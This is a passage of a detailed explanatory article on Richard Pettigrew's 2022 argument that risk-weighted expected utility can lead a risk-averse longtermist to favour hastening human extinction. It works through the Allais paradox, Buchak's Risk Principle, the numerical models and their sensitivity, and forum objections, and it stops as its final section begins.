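# Richard Pettigrew on risk aversion, longtermism and human extinction

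## Before 2022: the longtermist argument and the theory of risk that Pettigrew took up

Richard Pettigrew argued in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) that the usual case for preventing human extinction depends on risk neutrality, and that a moderately risk-averse person who accepts the same values and probabilities should prefer to hasten extinction. He intends this as a problem for longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. He writes that he hopes the argument is wrong somewhere, but he has not found where.

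Pettigrew has been Professor of Philosophy at the University of Bristol since 2014. He has a doctorate in mathematical logic, according to Academia Europaea's *Richard Pettigrew*, and gave the John Locke Lectures at Oxford in 2025. Most of his work is in formal epistemology, which uses mathematics to study what it is rational to believe and how strongly. As one might expect from that background, in his 2022 argument he grants the longtermists their ethics and most of their numbers but changes the rule for choosing under uncertainty.

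### The longtermist argument

The argument goes back to the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the gap between the second and third is vastly greater than that between the first and second.

To put numbers on this, Pettigrew supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that peace would keep the population at 10 billion throughout. Peace would then allow 10 billion billion (10^19) years of human life. The war that kills 99% of people cuts the population from 8 billion to 80 million, but if humanity recovers within a thousand years, the loss is a little under 8,000 billion life-years. The war that kills everyone also loses all the rest, more than 9 billion billion life-years,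 which is over a million times the first loss.

Suppose a donor with a fixed sum is choosing between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticidal nets, and in Pettigrew's example the donation has a 90% chance of saving ten small children who will each live another 70 years. That gives an expected 0.9 × 700 = 630 life-years. An imaginary Longtermism Fund would use the same money to lower the chance of extinction by one in a million billion (10^-15), a change too small to measure. Multiplying this reduction by 9 billion billion life-years gives about 9,000 expected life-years, about fourteen times as many as the nets.

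Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord have developed arguments of this kind, as have Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in joint work. Greaves and MacAskill think the margin is so large that even people who reject consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes determines what we ought to do, should accept the priorities that follow.

Life-years are a crude measure of value, since a year of torment counts for as much as a year of joy. Pettigrew doesn't use them in his own model, which includes the possibility of a long, miserable future that is worse than extinction. But he objects mainly to the multiplication.

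### Expected utility and the Allais paradox

The donor compared the two charities by their expected utility, multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. If an option's possible outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, its expected utility is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …. The rule of expected utility is to choose the option with the highest total. In ordinary decision theory, utilities measure how much the chooser wants each outcome. Consequentialists who borrow the theory keep the probabilities but use utilities to measure the impersonal goodness of each outcome instead.

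Nothing in consequentialism forces anyone to borrow this particular rule. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, a reworked version of the paper from August of that year, makes the point in terms of ends and means: an axiology, which is an account of how good each possible outcome is, supplies the ends, and a theory of rational choice has to say which uncertain means to take. Expected utility is one candidate for that theory. It has had a well-known problem since 1953, when the French economist Maurice Allais described four gambles. In the version that Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out, someone draws one of 100 tickets:

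| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Offered A or B, people typically take B, the certain million. Offered C or D, they typically take C, since an 11% chance is hardly better than a 10% chance and the prize in C is five times as large. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring B to A requires

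u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), which simplifies to 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring C to D requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), which simplifies to 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two simplified inequalities contradict each other, whatever the three numbers are. The table shows why. Within each pair, the two gambles pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, so those tickets drop out of an expected-utility comparison, and the choice between A and B becomes identical to the choice between C and D. People who choose B and C are still influenced by the first column. The one losing ticket looks terrible in A, where that column makes winning at least a million nearly certain, but it hardly registers in C, where the column pays nothing.

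Expected utility theory accounts for caution by allowing that each extra unit of a good may be worth less than the last. This account does not distinguish between two kinds of people, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. One person cannot tolerate more than a single cup of coffee. Another enjoys every cup as much as the one before but does not like to give up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two, but only the first does so because the second cup is worth less. Expected utility theory can reproduce the second person's choices only by misdescribing how much she likes coffee. The account also has a quantitative problem. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that someone who follows the theory, and who at every level of wealth refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110,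 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak, a philosopher now at Princeton, developed a theory for the second coffee drinker, called risk-weighted expected utility (REU), in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. It generalises earlier work by the economist John Quiggin. As Briggs (2015) stresses in a review also titled *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak presents REU as a rival account of ideal rationality, which means she claims that cautious choosers are making no mistake.

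Take an option with three possible outcomes and order them from worst to best, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. In expected utility the weight on each outcome is its probability. One can write that probability in a roundabout way, as the chance of getting at least that much minus the chance of getting more. The weight on u₂, for instance, is (p₂ + p₃) − p₃. So far nothing has changed. REU then applies a function R, the risk function, to each of these "at least" and "more than" probabilities before subtracting:

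REU = [1 − R(p₂ + p₃)]u₁ + [R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃)]u₂ + R(p₃)u₃

Pettigrew puts three conditions on R. It takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1; it is strictly increasing, so that a larger chance always counts for more; and it is continuous. If R(x) = x, the formula collapses back into expected utility. If R is convex, as R(x) = x^k is for any k above 1, bad outcomes weigh more than their probabilities and good outcomes weigh less. Pettigrew calls such a chooser risk-averse. (Buchak says "risk-avoidant", because she keeps "risk-averse" for anyone who prefers a less spread-out gamble, whatever the reason.)

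A trip to the beach, an example from Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), illustrates the arithmetic. The day will be cold with probability 0.2 and worth 2, warm with probability 0.4 and worth 3, or hot with probability 0.4 and worth 6, so its expected utility is 4. With R(x) = x², the weight on getting at least a warm day falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the weight on getting a hot one falls from 0.4 to 0.16. The weights on cold, warm and hot are then 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, and the trip is worth 3.12.

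A convex R also accommodates the Allais choices. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and keep R(x) = x². Gamble A is then worth 0.9901 and B is worth 1, while C is worth 0.02 and D is worth 0.0121. B is therefore preferred to A, and C to D, which is the common pattern.

Pettigrew's own example is a birdwatcher called Sheila. Each new species gives her exactly as much pleasure as the last, so a cautious choice can't be explained by her tiring of birds. At one reserve, Shapwick Heath, she is certain to see 49 new species. At another, Leighton Moss, she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. Under expected utility theory she should choose Leighton Moss, which has an expected utility of 50 against 49 for Shapwick Heath. Under REU, Shapwick Heath is worth 49 whatever her attitude to risk, and Leighton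 Moss is worth 100 × R(1/2), so she should choose Shapwick Heath whenever R(1/2) is below 0.49. If R(x) = x^k, this is true for any k above about 1.03, which is very close to risk neutrality (k = 1). With k = 2, she would prefer any guaranteed number of species above 25 to Leighton Moss.

It seems hard to call Sheila irrational for going to Shapwick Heath, but Pettigrew, for one, thought this was not enough to overthrow expected utility theory.

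### Pettigrew's earlier defence of expected utility

His article *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* appeared in the 2015 volume of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, and online in January 2016. In it he set out to show that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. The Stanford Encyclopedia groups the article with a family of proposals that describe outcomes more finely. On this approach, the losing ticket in gamble A yields $0 together with the regret of having passed up a certain million. Once that outcome has its own utility, the contradiction in the Allais choices disappears. But if any difference between gambles can count as a difference between outcomes, the theory may end up forbidding nothing. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, her reply to Pettigrew and Briggs, Buchak took both of them to hold that only people who maximise expected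 utility are rational, and rejected their arguments.

So Pettigrew had changed his mind by the time of his 2022 papers. In January of that year he wrote, without qualification, that expected utility theory is not the correct theory of rational choice, and he did not cite his earlier article. By August he had softened this to the claim that people are permitted to take risk into account, and perhaps required to.

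The reversal matters more for longtermism than for Sheila. The 2015 approach accounts for caution within the utilities. A longtermist who has already fixed the utilities as, say, total pleasure minus total pain cannot account for caution this way, because the donor's regret or unease is negligible compared with 10^19 years of life. Someone who still held the 2015 view could therefore allow Sheila her sure thing and still tell donors to maximise expected goodness, so Pettigrew's argument needs the decision rule itself to account for risk.

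Two of his books are on related subjects. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about how to make decisions when one's values will change, which raises the problem of combining the attitudes of several selves into one choice. *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) brings attitudes to risk into the theory of belief.

### Choosing for other people

Under REU, Sheila's attitude to risk is up to her. But a donor who tries to prevent extinction is gambling with other people's lives, and it is not obvious that her own attitude to risk should determine the choice. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) proposed a rule for such cases, the Risk Principle. Under this rule, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

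"Reasonable" is narrower here than "rational", because an attitude can be coherent and still be one that no sensible person would hold. Mogensen reports that Buchak gave a rough boundary in 2019, by which it is not unreasonable to care about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as about the better half, but that is near the limit. In the formula, this weighting is R(1/2) = 1/6, or a k of about 2.6. A birdwatcher with this weighting would take 17 certain species over Sheila's coin flip.

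Buchak supports the principle with the case of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat cures a spasm completely but causes intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice leaves mild pain if the muscle is pulled and moderate pain if it is a spasm. She thinks that if you cannot ask him, you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She also distinguishes attitudes to risk from ordinary tastes. The fact that most people like chocolate ice cream is a good enough reason to buy it for a stranger, even if a sizable minority would rather have vanilla, but the fact that most people would take a gamble is not a good enough reason to take it for him if a sizable minority would refuse. When choosing for someone else, we look for the choice that "no one could fault us for".

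In the 2017 paper, Buchak applies the principle to distributive justice rather than extinction, and uses it to argue that the interests of the worse off count for more. Following John Harsanyi and John Rawls, she asks what arrangement of society people would choose if they didn't know their own place in it. If they must be cautious, they will favour the people at the bottom. Buchak (2026) was still working on this link between caution and distributive justice in July 2026, when she presented a general schema for taking risks on behalf of others and several ways of filling it in.

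In 2019 she extended the principle to future people. Nobody knows the risk attitudes of people who do not yet exist, so under the Risk Principle one should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude for each of them. Any sensible way of combining those attitudes should then also be very cautious. As Mogensen sets it out, she concludes that decisions whose largest effects fall on a large group of future individuals should give much more than proportional weight to the worse consequences. She applied this conclusion to climate policy, where it comes close to the precautionary principle. The move from one person to a group is the weakest step in the argument, since the Risk Principle as worded covers only choices for an individual. Pettigrew later rewrote it to cover groups.

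Buchak discussed the choice between charities in the 2019 Parfit Memorial Lecture at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In Pettigrew's summary, Buchak reaches two verdicts. If we could spend a fixed sum either on lowering the chance of extinction or on improving the health of people alive now, we must try to avert extinction. But we must improve present health if the alternative is to raise the odds of a wonderful far future. The institute issued the text as a working paper, Buchak (2022), and *Utilitas* published it the following year.

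In the published version the status quo is a gamble with a catastrophe worth −100 (nuclear war is her example), a neutral course of events worth 0, and a marvellous one worth +100, such as the colonisation of other galaxies. Three programmes each add 1 unit of expected utility. Buchak leaves the probabilities of catastrophe and marvel open. If each is a tenth, and R(x) = x², the programmes compare as follows:

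| Programme | What it does | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential insurance | Cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 | 1 | 1.81 |
| Steady increase, such as health aid | Adds 1.25 to the neutral course of events | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | Raises the chance of the marvel by 0.01 | 1 | 0.21 |

Every strictly risk-averse chooser who follows REU ranks the three programmes in this order. A chooser who cared about almost nothing except the worst case could still prefer a programme that adds a little in every state, including catastrophe, to the insurance, because the insurance makes catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out. Buchak is also more guarded in the article than in Pettigrew's summary of the lecture. The ranking assumes that the three programmes are equally good on average, which real ones are unlikely to be. She leaves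 open whether donors should use their own attitude to risk, that of the people they are trying to help, or some objectively correct one, and says only that there may be a good case for caution.

In this model, risk aversion is a reason to work against catastrophe. Three years after the lecture, Pettigrew used the same decision theory to reach the opposite conclusion, because the worst outcome differs between the two models. Buchak's worst outcome is the catastrophe itself, so giving more weight to the worst case strengthens the reason to prevent it. Pettigrew's model has four possible futures, and extinction is only the second worst.

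## 2022: the calculation in which a risk-averse donor prefers extinction

Pettigrew considers four futures. In the best, the long happy future, humanity survives for a billion years with about 10 billion people alive at any time, nearly all of them living with extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment. In the long miserable future, just as many people live for just as long in unremitting pain, perhaps as slaves of an oligarchy. In the third, humanity goes extinct within a century. The mediocre future covers anything better than extinction but much worse than the long happy future, such as a billion years of lives that are on average barely worth living, or a much shorter period of very happy ones.

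A donor with a large sum can do nothing or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction and to make future lives happy. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

To compare the futures, Pettigrew assumes total human hedonism, the view that an outcome's value is the total human pleasure in it minus the total human pain. He doesn't endorse this view, but it is simple and many longtermists hold it. He measures value in utiles, where one utile is the value of one year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure.

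### The January version

In January 2022 Pettigrew began with letters in place of most numbers and specified only how each donation shifts the probabilities. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation adds 6ε to the chance of extinction, where ε is a tiny probability, and takes 2ε from each of the other three futures. A donation to the Happy Future Fund takes 6ε from extinction and adds 3ε to the happy future, 2ε to the mediocre one and ε to the miserable one. The miserable future becomes more likely because an attempt to secure a long and happy future may secure a long but miserable one. He also points out that research into a danger, including AI safety research, can give someone the means to hold whole societies to ransom.

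If the happy, mediocre, extinction and miserable futures have utilities w, v, u and −t, the Happy Future Fund has the highest expected utility and the Quiet End Foundation the lowest whenever 3u + t < w + v and 6u + t < 3w + 2v. Both conditions hold if the mediocre future is much better than extinction and the miserable future is at most as bad as the happy one is good.

Later in the paper he values the happy future at 10^19 utiles, with a probability of 10^-6; extinction at 10^6 utiles, with a probability of 10^-3; and the miserable future at −10^19 utiles, with a probability of 10^-9. The mediocre future is worth 10^13 utiles and takes the remaining probability. He sets ε at 10^-10. With the risk function R(x) = x^1.5, giving to the Quiet End Foundation is worth about 3 billion utiles more than doing nothing, and giving to the Happy Future Fund about 1.5 billion less.

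This result depends heavily on the fixed shifts in probability. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation is supposed to change very little, but it lowers the probability of the miserable future, the worst outcome, by 2 × 10^-10, which is a fifth of that future's probability. It lowers the probability of the happy future by the same amount, which is only one part in 5,000. With these shifts, even someone who maximises expected utility would think donating to the Quiet End Foundation only 2,000 utiles worse than doing nothing, and a k of about 1.08 is enough to produce Pettigrew's ranking.

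### The August version

In August Pettigrew replaced the fixed shifts with proportional ones, which are easier to defend. Each charity now moves the chance of extinction by 10^-5, up or down, and the other three futures gain or lose in proportion to the probabilities they already had. (He describes the shift in words as "one in ten thousand", but his formulas use 10^-5, which is one in a hundred thousand.) He also changed most of the other numbers:

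| Future | Value in utiles | Probability | Weight in REU at k = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long happy | 10^19 | 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-8 |
| Mediocre | 10^11 | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 10^-2 | about 0.015 |
| Long miserable | −10^19 | 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-7 |

Pettigrew considers a 1% chance of extinction this century conservative. He makes the happy future a hundred times as likely as the miserable one because he grants longtermists their expectation that human well-being will keep growing as it has in the past.

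The mediocre future is worth a surprisingly low 10^11 utiles, the equivalent of 10 billion people living very happily for ten years. If that value is spread over a billion years, each mediocre year of life is worth a hundred-millionth of a very happy one, or about a third of a second of extraordinary pleasure. Extinction is worth 10^4 utiles because it comes after a hundred years at that level.

The Happy Future Fund multiplies the probability of each future in which humanity survives by 1 + 10^-5/0.99. The happy future contributes 10^14 utiles to the expected utility of doing nothing, so this increase adds about 1.01 billion. The miserable future subtracts 10 million and the mediocre future adds 1 million, for a total gain of about a billion utiles. By comparison, saving a hundred small children for certain would add about 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of happiness. The Quiet End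 Foundation lowers expected utility by about as much as the Happy Future Fund raises it.

Now take a donor with k = 1.5. If she were choosing Sheila's birdwatching trip, she would accept 36 certain species in place of an even chance of 100, or 4 in place of a 10% chance of 100. Pettigrew calls this moderate risk aversion. He reports that such a donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the Happy Future Fund. His August paper gives the ranking without the sums behind it, but they follow from the table. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation has these effects:

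| Future | Change in expected utility | Change in REU at k = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long happy | −1,010 million | −4.8 million |
| Mediocre | −1.0 million | −1.5 million |
| Extinction within a century | negligible | negligible |
| Long miserable | +10.1 million | +15.2 million |
| Total | about −1,001 million | about +9 million |

The reversal comes mainly from the weight on the happy future, which falls by a factor of more than 300, while the weight on the miserable future rises only by half, from 10^-7 to 1.5 × 10^-7. A risk function of this shape gives very little weight to small chances of very good outcomes, so most of the longtermist's billion utiles disappear and the 15 million from averted misery exceed what remains.

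By this measure, doing nothing is worth about −1.1 × 10^12 utiles, while certain extinction is worth 10^4. The donor should therefore prefer certain extinction to humanity's present prospects, and consider any small increase in the probability of extinction an improvement.

### How much risk aversion it takes

Pettigrew doesn't give a general condition for this result, but his model yields an approximate one. Let p be the chance of the happy future, s the chance of the miserable one, and M the value of the mediocre one. Suppose a donation to the Quiet End Foundation cuts the probability of every future in which humanity survives by a small fraction δ.

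- The happy future contributes 10^19 × p^k to REU, and the donation reduces this by about kδ × 10^19 × p^k.
- The mediocre future contributes about M × 0.99^k, and the donation reduces this by about kδ × M × 0.99^k.
- The miserable future has a weight of 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is very close to ks. It contributes −ks × 10^19, and the donation removes a fraction δ of that loss, for a gain of kδ × s × 10^19.

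The factor kδ appears in all three, so it cancels. The donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation when

10^19 × (s − p^k) > M × 0.99^k.

With the August numbers, this is true for any k above about 1.41. That is not an extreme attitude: a birdwatcher at the threshold would want 38 certain species before giving up her coin flip for 100. Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution, a k of about 2.6, is much further out. (Between about 1.38 and 1.41 there is an odd gap, in which certain extinction is better than the status quo but a small donation should still go to the Happy Future Fund. REU is not linear in probabilities, so a small step towards extinction can be bad even though going all the way would be good.)

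The condition also shows which assumptions the result is sensitive to. At k = 1.5, the donor would prefer the Happy Future Fund if the chance of the miserable future were below about 4 × 10^-8, which is 40% of what Pettigrew assumes. Nobody can estimate that probability even to within a factor of ten. The donor would also prefer the Happy Future Fund if the mediocre future were worth more than about 7 × 10^11 utiles, equivalent to seventy very happy years for each of 10 billion people. Pettigrew's August figure is equivalent to ten such years each, but in January he had valued the mediocre future at 10^13 utiles, or a thousand years each. Had he kept the January figure, the donor with k = 1.5 would have preferred the Happy Future Fund.

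A more cautious donor can prefer extinction at a lower chance of misery, but only up to a point. As k rises, the happy future soon stops mattering, while the mediocre future keeps nearly all its weight because it is nearly certain. The miserable future still has to outweigh the mediocre one, so s × 10^19 must exceed roughly 10^11, which means s must exceed roughly 10^-8. At Buchak's limit, the required chance is just under 10^-8. For a one-in-a-billion chance of misery to be enough, k would have to be about 230, which is more caution than any sensible person has.

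The January numbers fail this test by a wide margin. If the shifts are proportional, the averted misery contributes at most 10^10 to the left side of the inequality, while the mediocre future contributes about 10^13 to the right, so a donor with a moderate k would not prefer extinction. In August Pettigrew made the shifts more plausible, but he also had to make the mediocre future worth a hundredth as much and the miserable future a hundred times as likely.

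### Pettigrew's robustness tests

Pettigrew varied several of the August assumptions and plotted the results, but none of his graphs shows the effect of changing only the value of the mediocre future or only the chance of the miserable one.

Pettigrew first varied the prior chance of extinction, which Toby Ord puts at one in six and forecasters on Metaculus put at one in fifty in August 2022. He found that for k of 1.5 or more the Quiet End Foundation ranks above the Happy Future Fund whatever the figure. This agrees with the condition above, since a higher chance of extinction makes the mediocre future less likely, and that future is the main thing that counts against the Quiet End Foundation at high k. He also varied the size of the charities' effect, from one in ten million upwards, and the ranking again stayed the same, as it must for small effects because δ cancels.

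Pettigrew next supposes that both charities also try to improve the future, as longtermists say they want to do. He includes the Quiet End Foundation because it could spend part of its money this way too. He multiplies the chance of the happy future by 2n and that of the mediocre future by n, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Because the mediocre future already has nearly all the probability, this roughly doubles the chance of the happy future and divides the chance of the miserable one by about n.

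At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund takes the lead almost immediately as n rises. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it is still ahead at n = 9. Pettigrew concedes that the ranking is no longer robust here, because it is very sensitive to the degree of risk aversion. He adds that at k = 2 the charities would have to shift their efforts dramatically towards improving the future before the Happy Future Fund won. By the approximate condition, it would win at an n of just under 10. Later critics went further and argued that a risk-averse donor should work directly on reducing misery.

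### Changing what counts as good

To see whether the result depends on hedonism, Pettigrew considers several other accounts of goodness, beginning with those that count more minds. Including animals, or artificial minds such as robots and people in computer simulations, adds pleasure to the happy future and suffering to the miserable one. If this multiplies every value by the same factor, the REU ranking doesn't change. If the additional minds are artificial ones that would hardly exist before an early extinction, only the three futures in which humanity survives grow in value or disvalue, and the Quiet End Foundation's advantage increases. The same is true of the larger populations that could exist if humanity spread beyond Earth.

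He also thinks there is some reason to expect the additional minds to do badly. Average human well-being has risen greatly over the past few centuries, but the well-being of livestock has plummeted while their numbers have grown, and artificial minds might fare no better than livestock.

Higher goods such as art, science and philosophy are a more promising addition because a flourishing civilisation is better for producing them, while their absence from a miserable one is neutral rather than bad. If they make the happy future valuable enough, even a risk-averse donor should give to the Happy Future Fund. On Pettigrew's graphs, the happy future would have to be about 2.5 times as good for k = 1.5 and about 8 times as good for k = 1.6. The approximate condition gives 2.9 and 9, which is close enough for numbers read off a graph. Higher goods can therefore justify giving to the fund for a mildly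 risk-averse donor, but hardly for one at k = 2, where the happy future would have to be about 900 times as good.

Another proposal is that the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself, whatever they do and however they feel. Pettigrew replies that humans are valuable because of what they can do, such as loving one another and making art, and that in the miserable future they never do these things. He doesn't consider how the proposal would affect the value of the mediocre future, where it is strongest. Adding just six hundred-millionths of a utile to the value of each life-year in a billion-year mediocre future would reverse the result at k = 1.5. So someone who accepts even a very weak version of the proposal can resist his argument while agreeing that the miserable future is as bad as he says.

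He gives a similar answer to two further suggestions, that people want humanity to continue and that we owe it to earlier generations to carry on. He thinks that people want humanity to continue in a way that is good on balance, and that our ancestors wanted the same, so neither the wish nor the obligation would count in favour of a universally miserable existence.

Pettigrew gives bliss and agony equal and opposite values, which may be generous to longtermists. In a footnote to the January version, Pettigrew mentions the view that pain can be more intense than pleasure, in which case even expected utility might favour the Quiet End Foundation. For that to happen with the August probabilities, the miserable future would have to be about a hundred times as bad as the happy one is good.

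### Objections on the Effective Altruism Forum

Pettigrew also posted the August argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Several readers there objected to REU or to his probabilities.

A user called alejandro explained Sheila's choice by regret, as others had explained the Allais choices. If regret after an empty trip to Leighton Moss would reduce her pleasure by more than two species' worth, she should choose Shapwick Heath even under expected utility theory. He thought he would probably not make the Allais choices if he could immediately forget having chosen, and was weakly inclined to keep expected utility theory.

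Pettigrew agreed that a theory of regret can explain the Allais choices. He said that deciding between such a theory and Buchak's would require finding cases where they lead to different choices. Extinction looks like one of those cases, since a donor's regret is too slight to matter at such stakes. Pettigrew mentioned that Buchak has another argument for her theory that doesn't rely on intuitions about Allais, but he granted that it is complicated and may not be as persuasive. If regret does explain why people find Sheila's choice sensible, the example doesn't support the step that leads to extinction.

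Another commenter, whom Pettigrew addresses as Richard, thought the argument was a good reason to reject REU. The commenter argued that people find the theory attractive because it fits the cautious choices ordinary people make, but ordinary people would think you were insane if you asked them whether to destroy the world to avoid a one in 10 million risk of a terrible future when a wonderful one was far more likely. The question is fair, since at k = 1.5 Pettigrew's model does rank certain extinction above the status quo.

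Pettigrew replied that expected utility is no more intuitive at this scale, because it can favour raising the chance of a billion-year future by one in 10^14 over saving a million lives now. (On his own figures it would not, as that increase is worth only 100,000 utiles, but an increase of one in 10^11 would make the same point.) He also suggested that ordinary people may be rejecting hedonism rather than REU. The commenter answered that people do not accept expected utility merely because it is intuitive, so counterintuitive results count less against it. He also doubted that people were rejecting hedonism. The example assumes only that the worst future is as bad as the best is good, and he could not imagine people defending their refusal by saying that a billion years of universal suffering just isn't that bad.

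That answer seems right against an argument for REU that appeals to ordinary caution, since such an argument must also take account of ordinary people's reaction to this case. It would not trouble someone who accepts REU on other grounds.

The same commenter doubted that the miserable future was as likely as one in 10 million, arguing that people whose lives were unbearable could end them unless their rulers had total control, and that rulers with that much control could just as easily make their subjects blissful. Pettigrew replied that people often go on living when their lives are no longer worth living, out of hope, attachment to others or an instinct for survival. Asked about probabilities three to six orders of magnitude lower, he said that the result was "reasonably sensitive" to the probability, but that greater risk aversion would make up for ever lower probabilities. With his August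 values, greater risk aversion almost stops making up for them at about 10^-8, one order of magnitude below his own estimate. At three orders of magnitude below his estimate, k would have to be about 460.

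## 2022: whose attitude to risk should decide, and the first objections

The calculation so far applies only to donors who are risk-averse. A risk-neutral longtermist can accept every number in it and still give to the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew has a second argument that she too should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

The two arguments share their first two premises. The first is that the morally correct choice is whatever the correct decision theory requires when you apply it with some attitudes of your own and some that morality supplies. The second is that this theory is REU. The arguments differ on the third premise, which specifies which attitudes are yours and which come from morality. In the first argument, you take the utilities from morality but use your own probabilities and your own attitude to risk, as long as these are rational and reasonable. In the second, you still use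 your own probabilities, but you get the attitude to risk by combining those of the people your choice may affect. The fourth premise therefore differs too. In the first argument, it is that a moderately risk-averse donor maximises REU by giving to the Quiet End Foundation, and in the second, it is that every donor does.

### The climbers and the revised Risk Principle

Pettigrew supports the new premise with a story about eight climbers roped together on a snow-covered mountain. Their leader has reached a treacherous stretch that is nearly impossible to climb back down. The rope gives little protection there, so if she falls, all eight will fall and suffer serious injuries. The weather is changing and she has no time to consult the others. She knows that they all agree on how good it would be to reach the summit, how bad it would be to be injured, and how likely each outcome is. Under expected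 utility theory they would therefore all want the same thing, but REU allows them to disagree, and in the story five would go on and three would turn back.

Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He infers that when a choice could seriously harm people, the attitudes of the more cautious among them should get extra weight. But the same verdict follows if nobody should face serious injury on a climb they would have refused, and that explanation doesn't require weighing people's attitudes against each other. It fits Buchak's Risk Principle better than Pettigrew's own, since a single reluctant climber would be enough reason to turn back.

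Pettigrew rejects Buchak's principle as she states it, because it requires the most cautious reasonable attitude whenever you don't know the other person's. Suppose you know that someone likes risk but not how much. Under Buchak's principle, you would have to choose for him as if he were extremely cautious, even though you know he isn't. Restricting the principle to attitudes that your evidence doesn't rule out would fix this case, but Pettigrew thinks the result would still be too strong. You could not take a gamble for someone if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that he would refuse it. Pettigrew thinks that a person who turned out to be that one in a million would disagree with your decision but could hardly fault you for it.

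Extending the principle to groups makes it even stricter. A reasonable person can be cautious enough to think the dangers of nuclear power outweigh its benefits, yet a government may build nuclear power stations if the great majority think otherwise. Pettigrew also thinks the principle should not cover choices that cannot harm anyone. If you are choosing a holiday for yourself and a cautious friend, you do nothing wrong by picking Bucharest, which will be either good or wonderful, over Budapest, which is certain to be very good.

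His revised Risk Principle, which Pettigrew had already proposed in January 2022, applies only where harm is possible. It has three clauses:

1. When you choose for one person whose attitude to risk you don't know, combine the attitudes that your evidence says he might have. Take account of how likely each one is, but give the cautious ones more weight than their likelihood alone would justify.
2. When you choose for a group whose members differ, combine their attitudes and give more weight to the more cautious members.
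3. When you don't know the attitudes within the group, or don't know which group your choice will affect, apply the second clause to each possible population. Then combine the results according to how likely each population is, again giving extra weight to the cautious ones.

The extinction argument needs the third clause, because different people exist in each of the four futures. Pettigrew expects it to be hard to say in general how such cases work, but he is certain that if you would refuse a risky option on behalf of each possible population considered alone, you should also refuse it when you don't know which population there will be. Experiments suggest that most people today are risk-averse, and he expects this to continue, so each possible population probably contains many cautious people.

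He leaves open how to combine the attitudes and how much extra weight caution should get. As an illustration, he suggests averaging the risk functions of the *n* people in a group:

R_G = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + … + λₙRₙ

The weights λ are never negative, add up to 1, and are larger for more risk-averse people. Pettigrew thinks the principle is definite enough for his purposes.

The details of this average matter more than he allows. Suppose that risk-neutral people have 10% of the weight and people with k = 2 have the other 90%. With the August probabilities, the group's weight on the long happy future is 0.1 × 10^-5 + 0.9 × 10^-10, or about 10^-6. Its weight on the long miserable future is about 0.1 × 10^-7 + 0.9 × 2 × 10^-7, or 1.9 × 10^-7. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, so it now counts about five times as much, and the donor should give to the Happy Future Fund. The least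 cautious people determine nearly all of the happy future's weight in the average, because cautious people give such a small chance of a good outcome almost no weight.

In this example, the Quiet End Foundation comes out ahead only if risk-neutral people have less than about 1.8% of the weight. If they made up a tenth of the population, everyone else would each need about six times the weight of a risk-neutral person. Averaging the exponents instead would give a k of 1.9, and the Quiet End Foundation would win easily. So even if nearly everyone is cautious, Pettigrew's stronger conclusion depends on a method of combination that he doesn't specify, and the only method he mentions tends to work against it.

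### Why a utilitarian should defer at all

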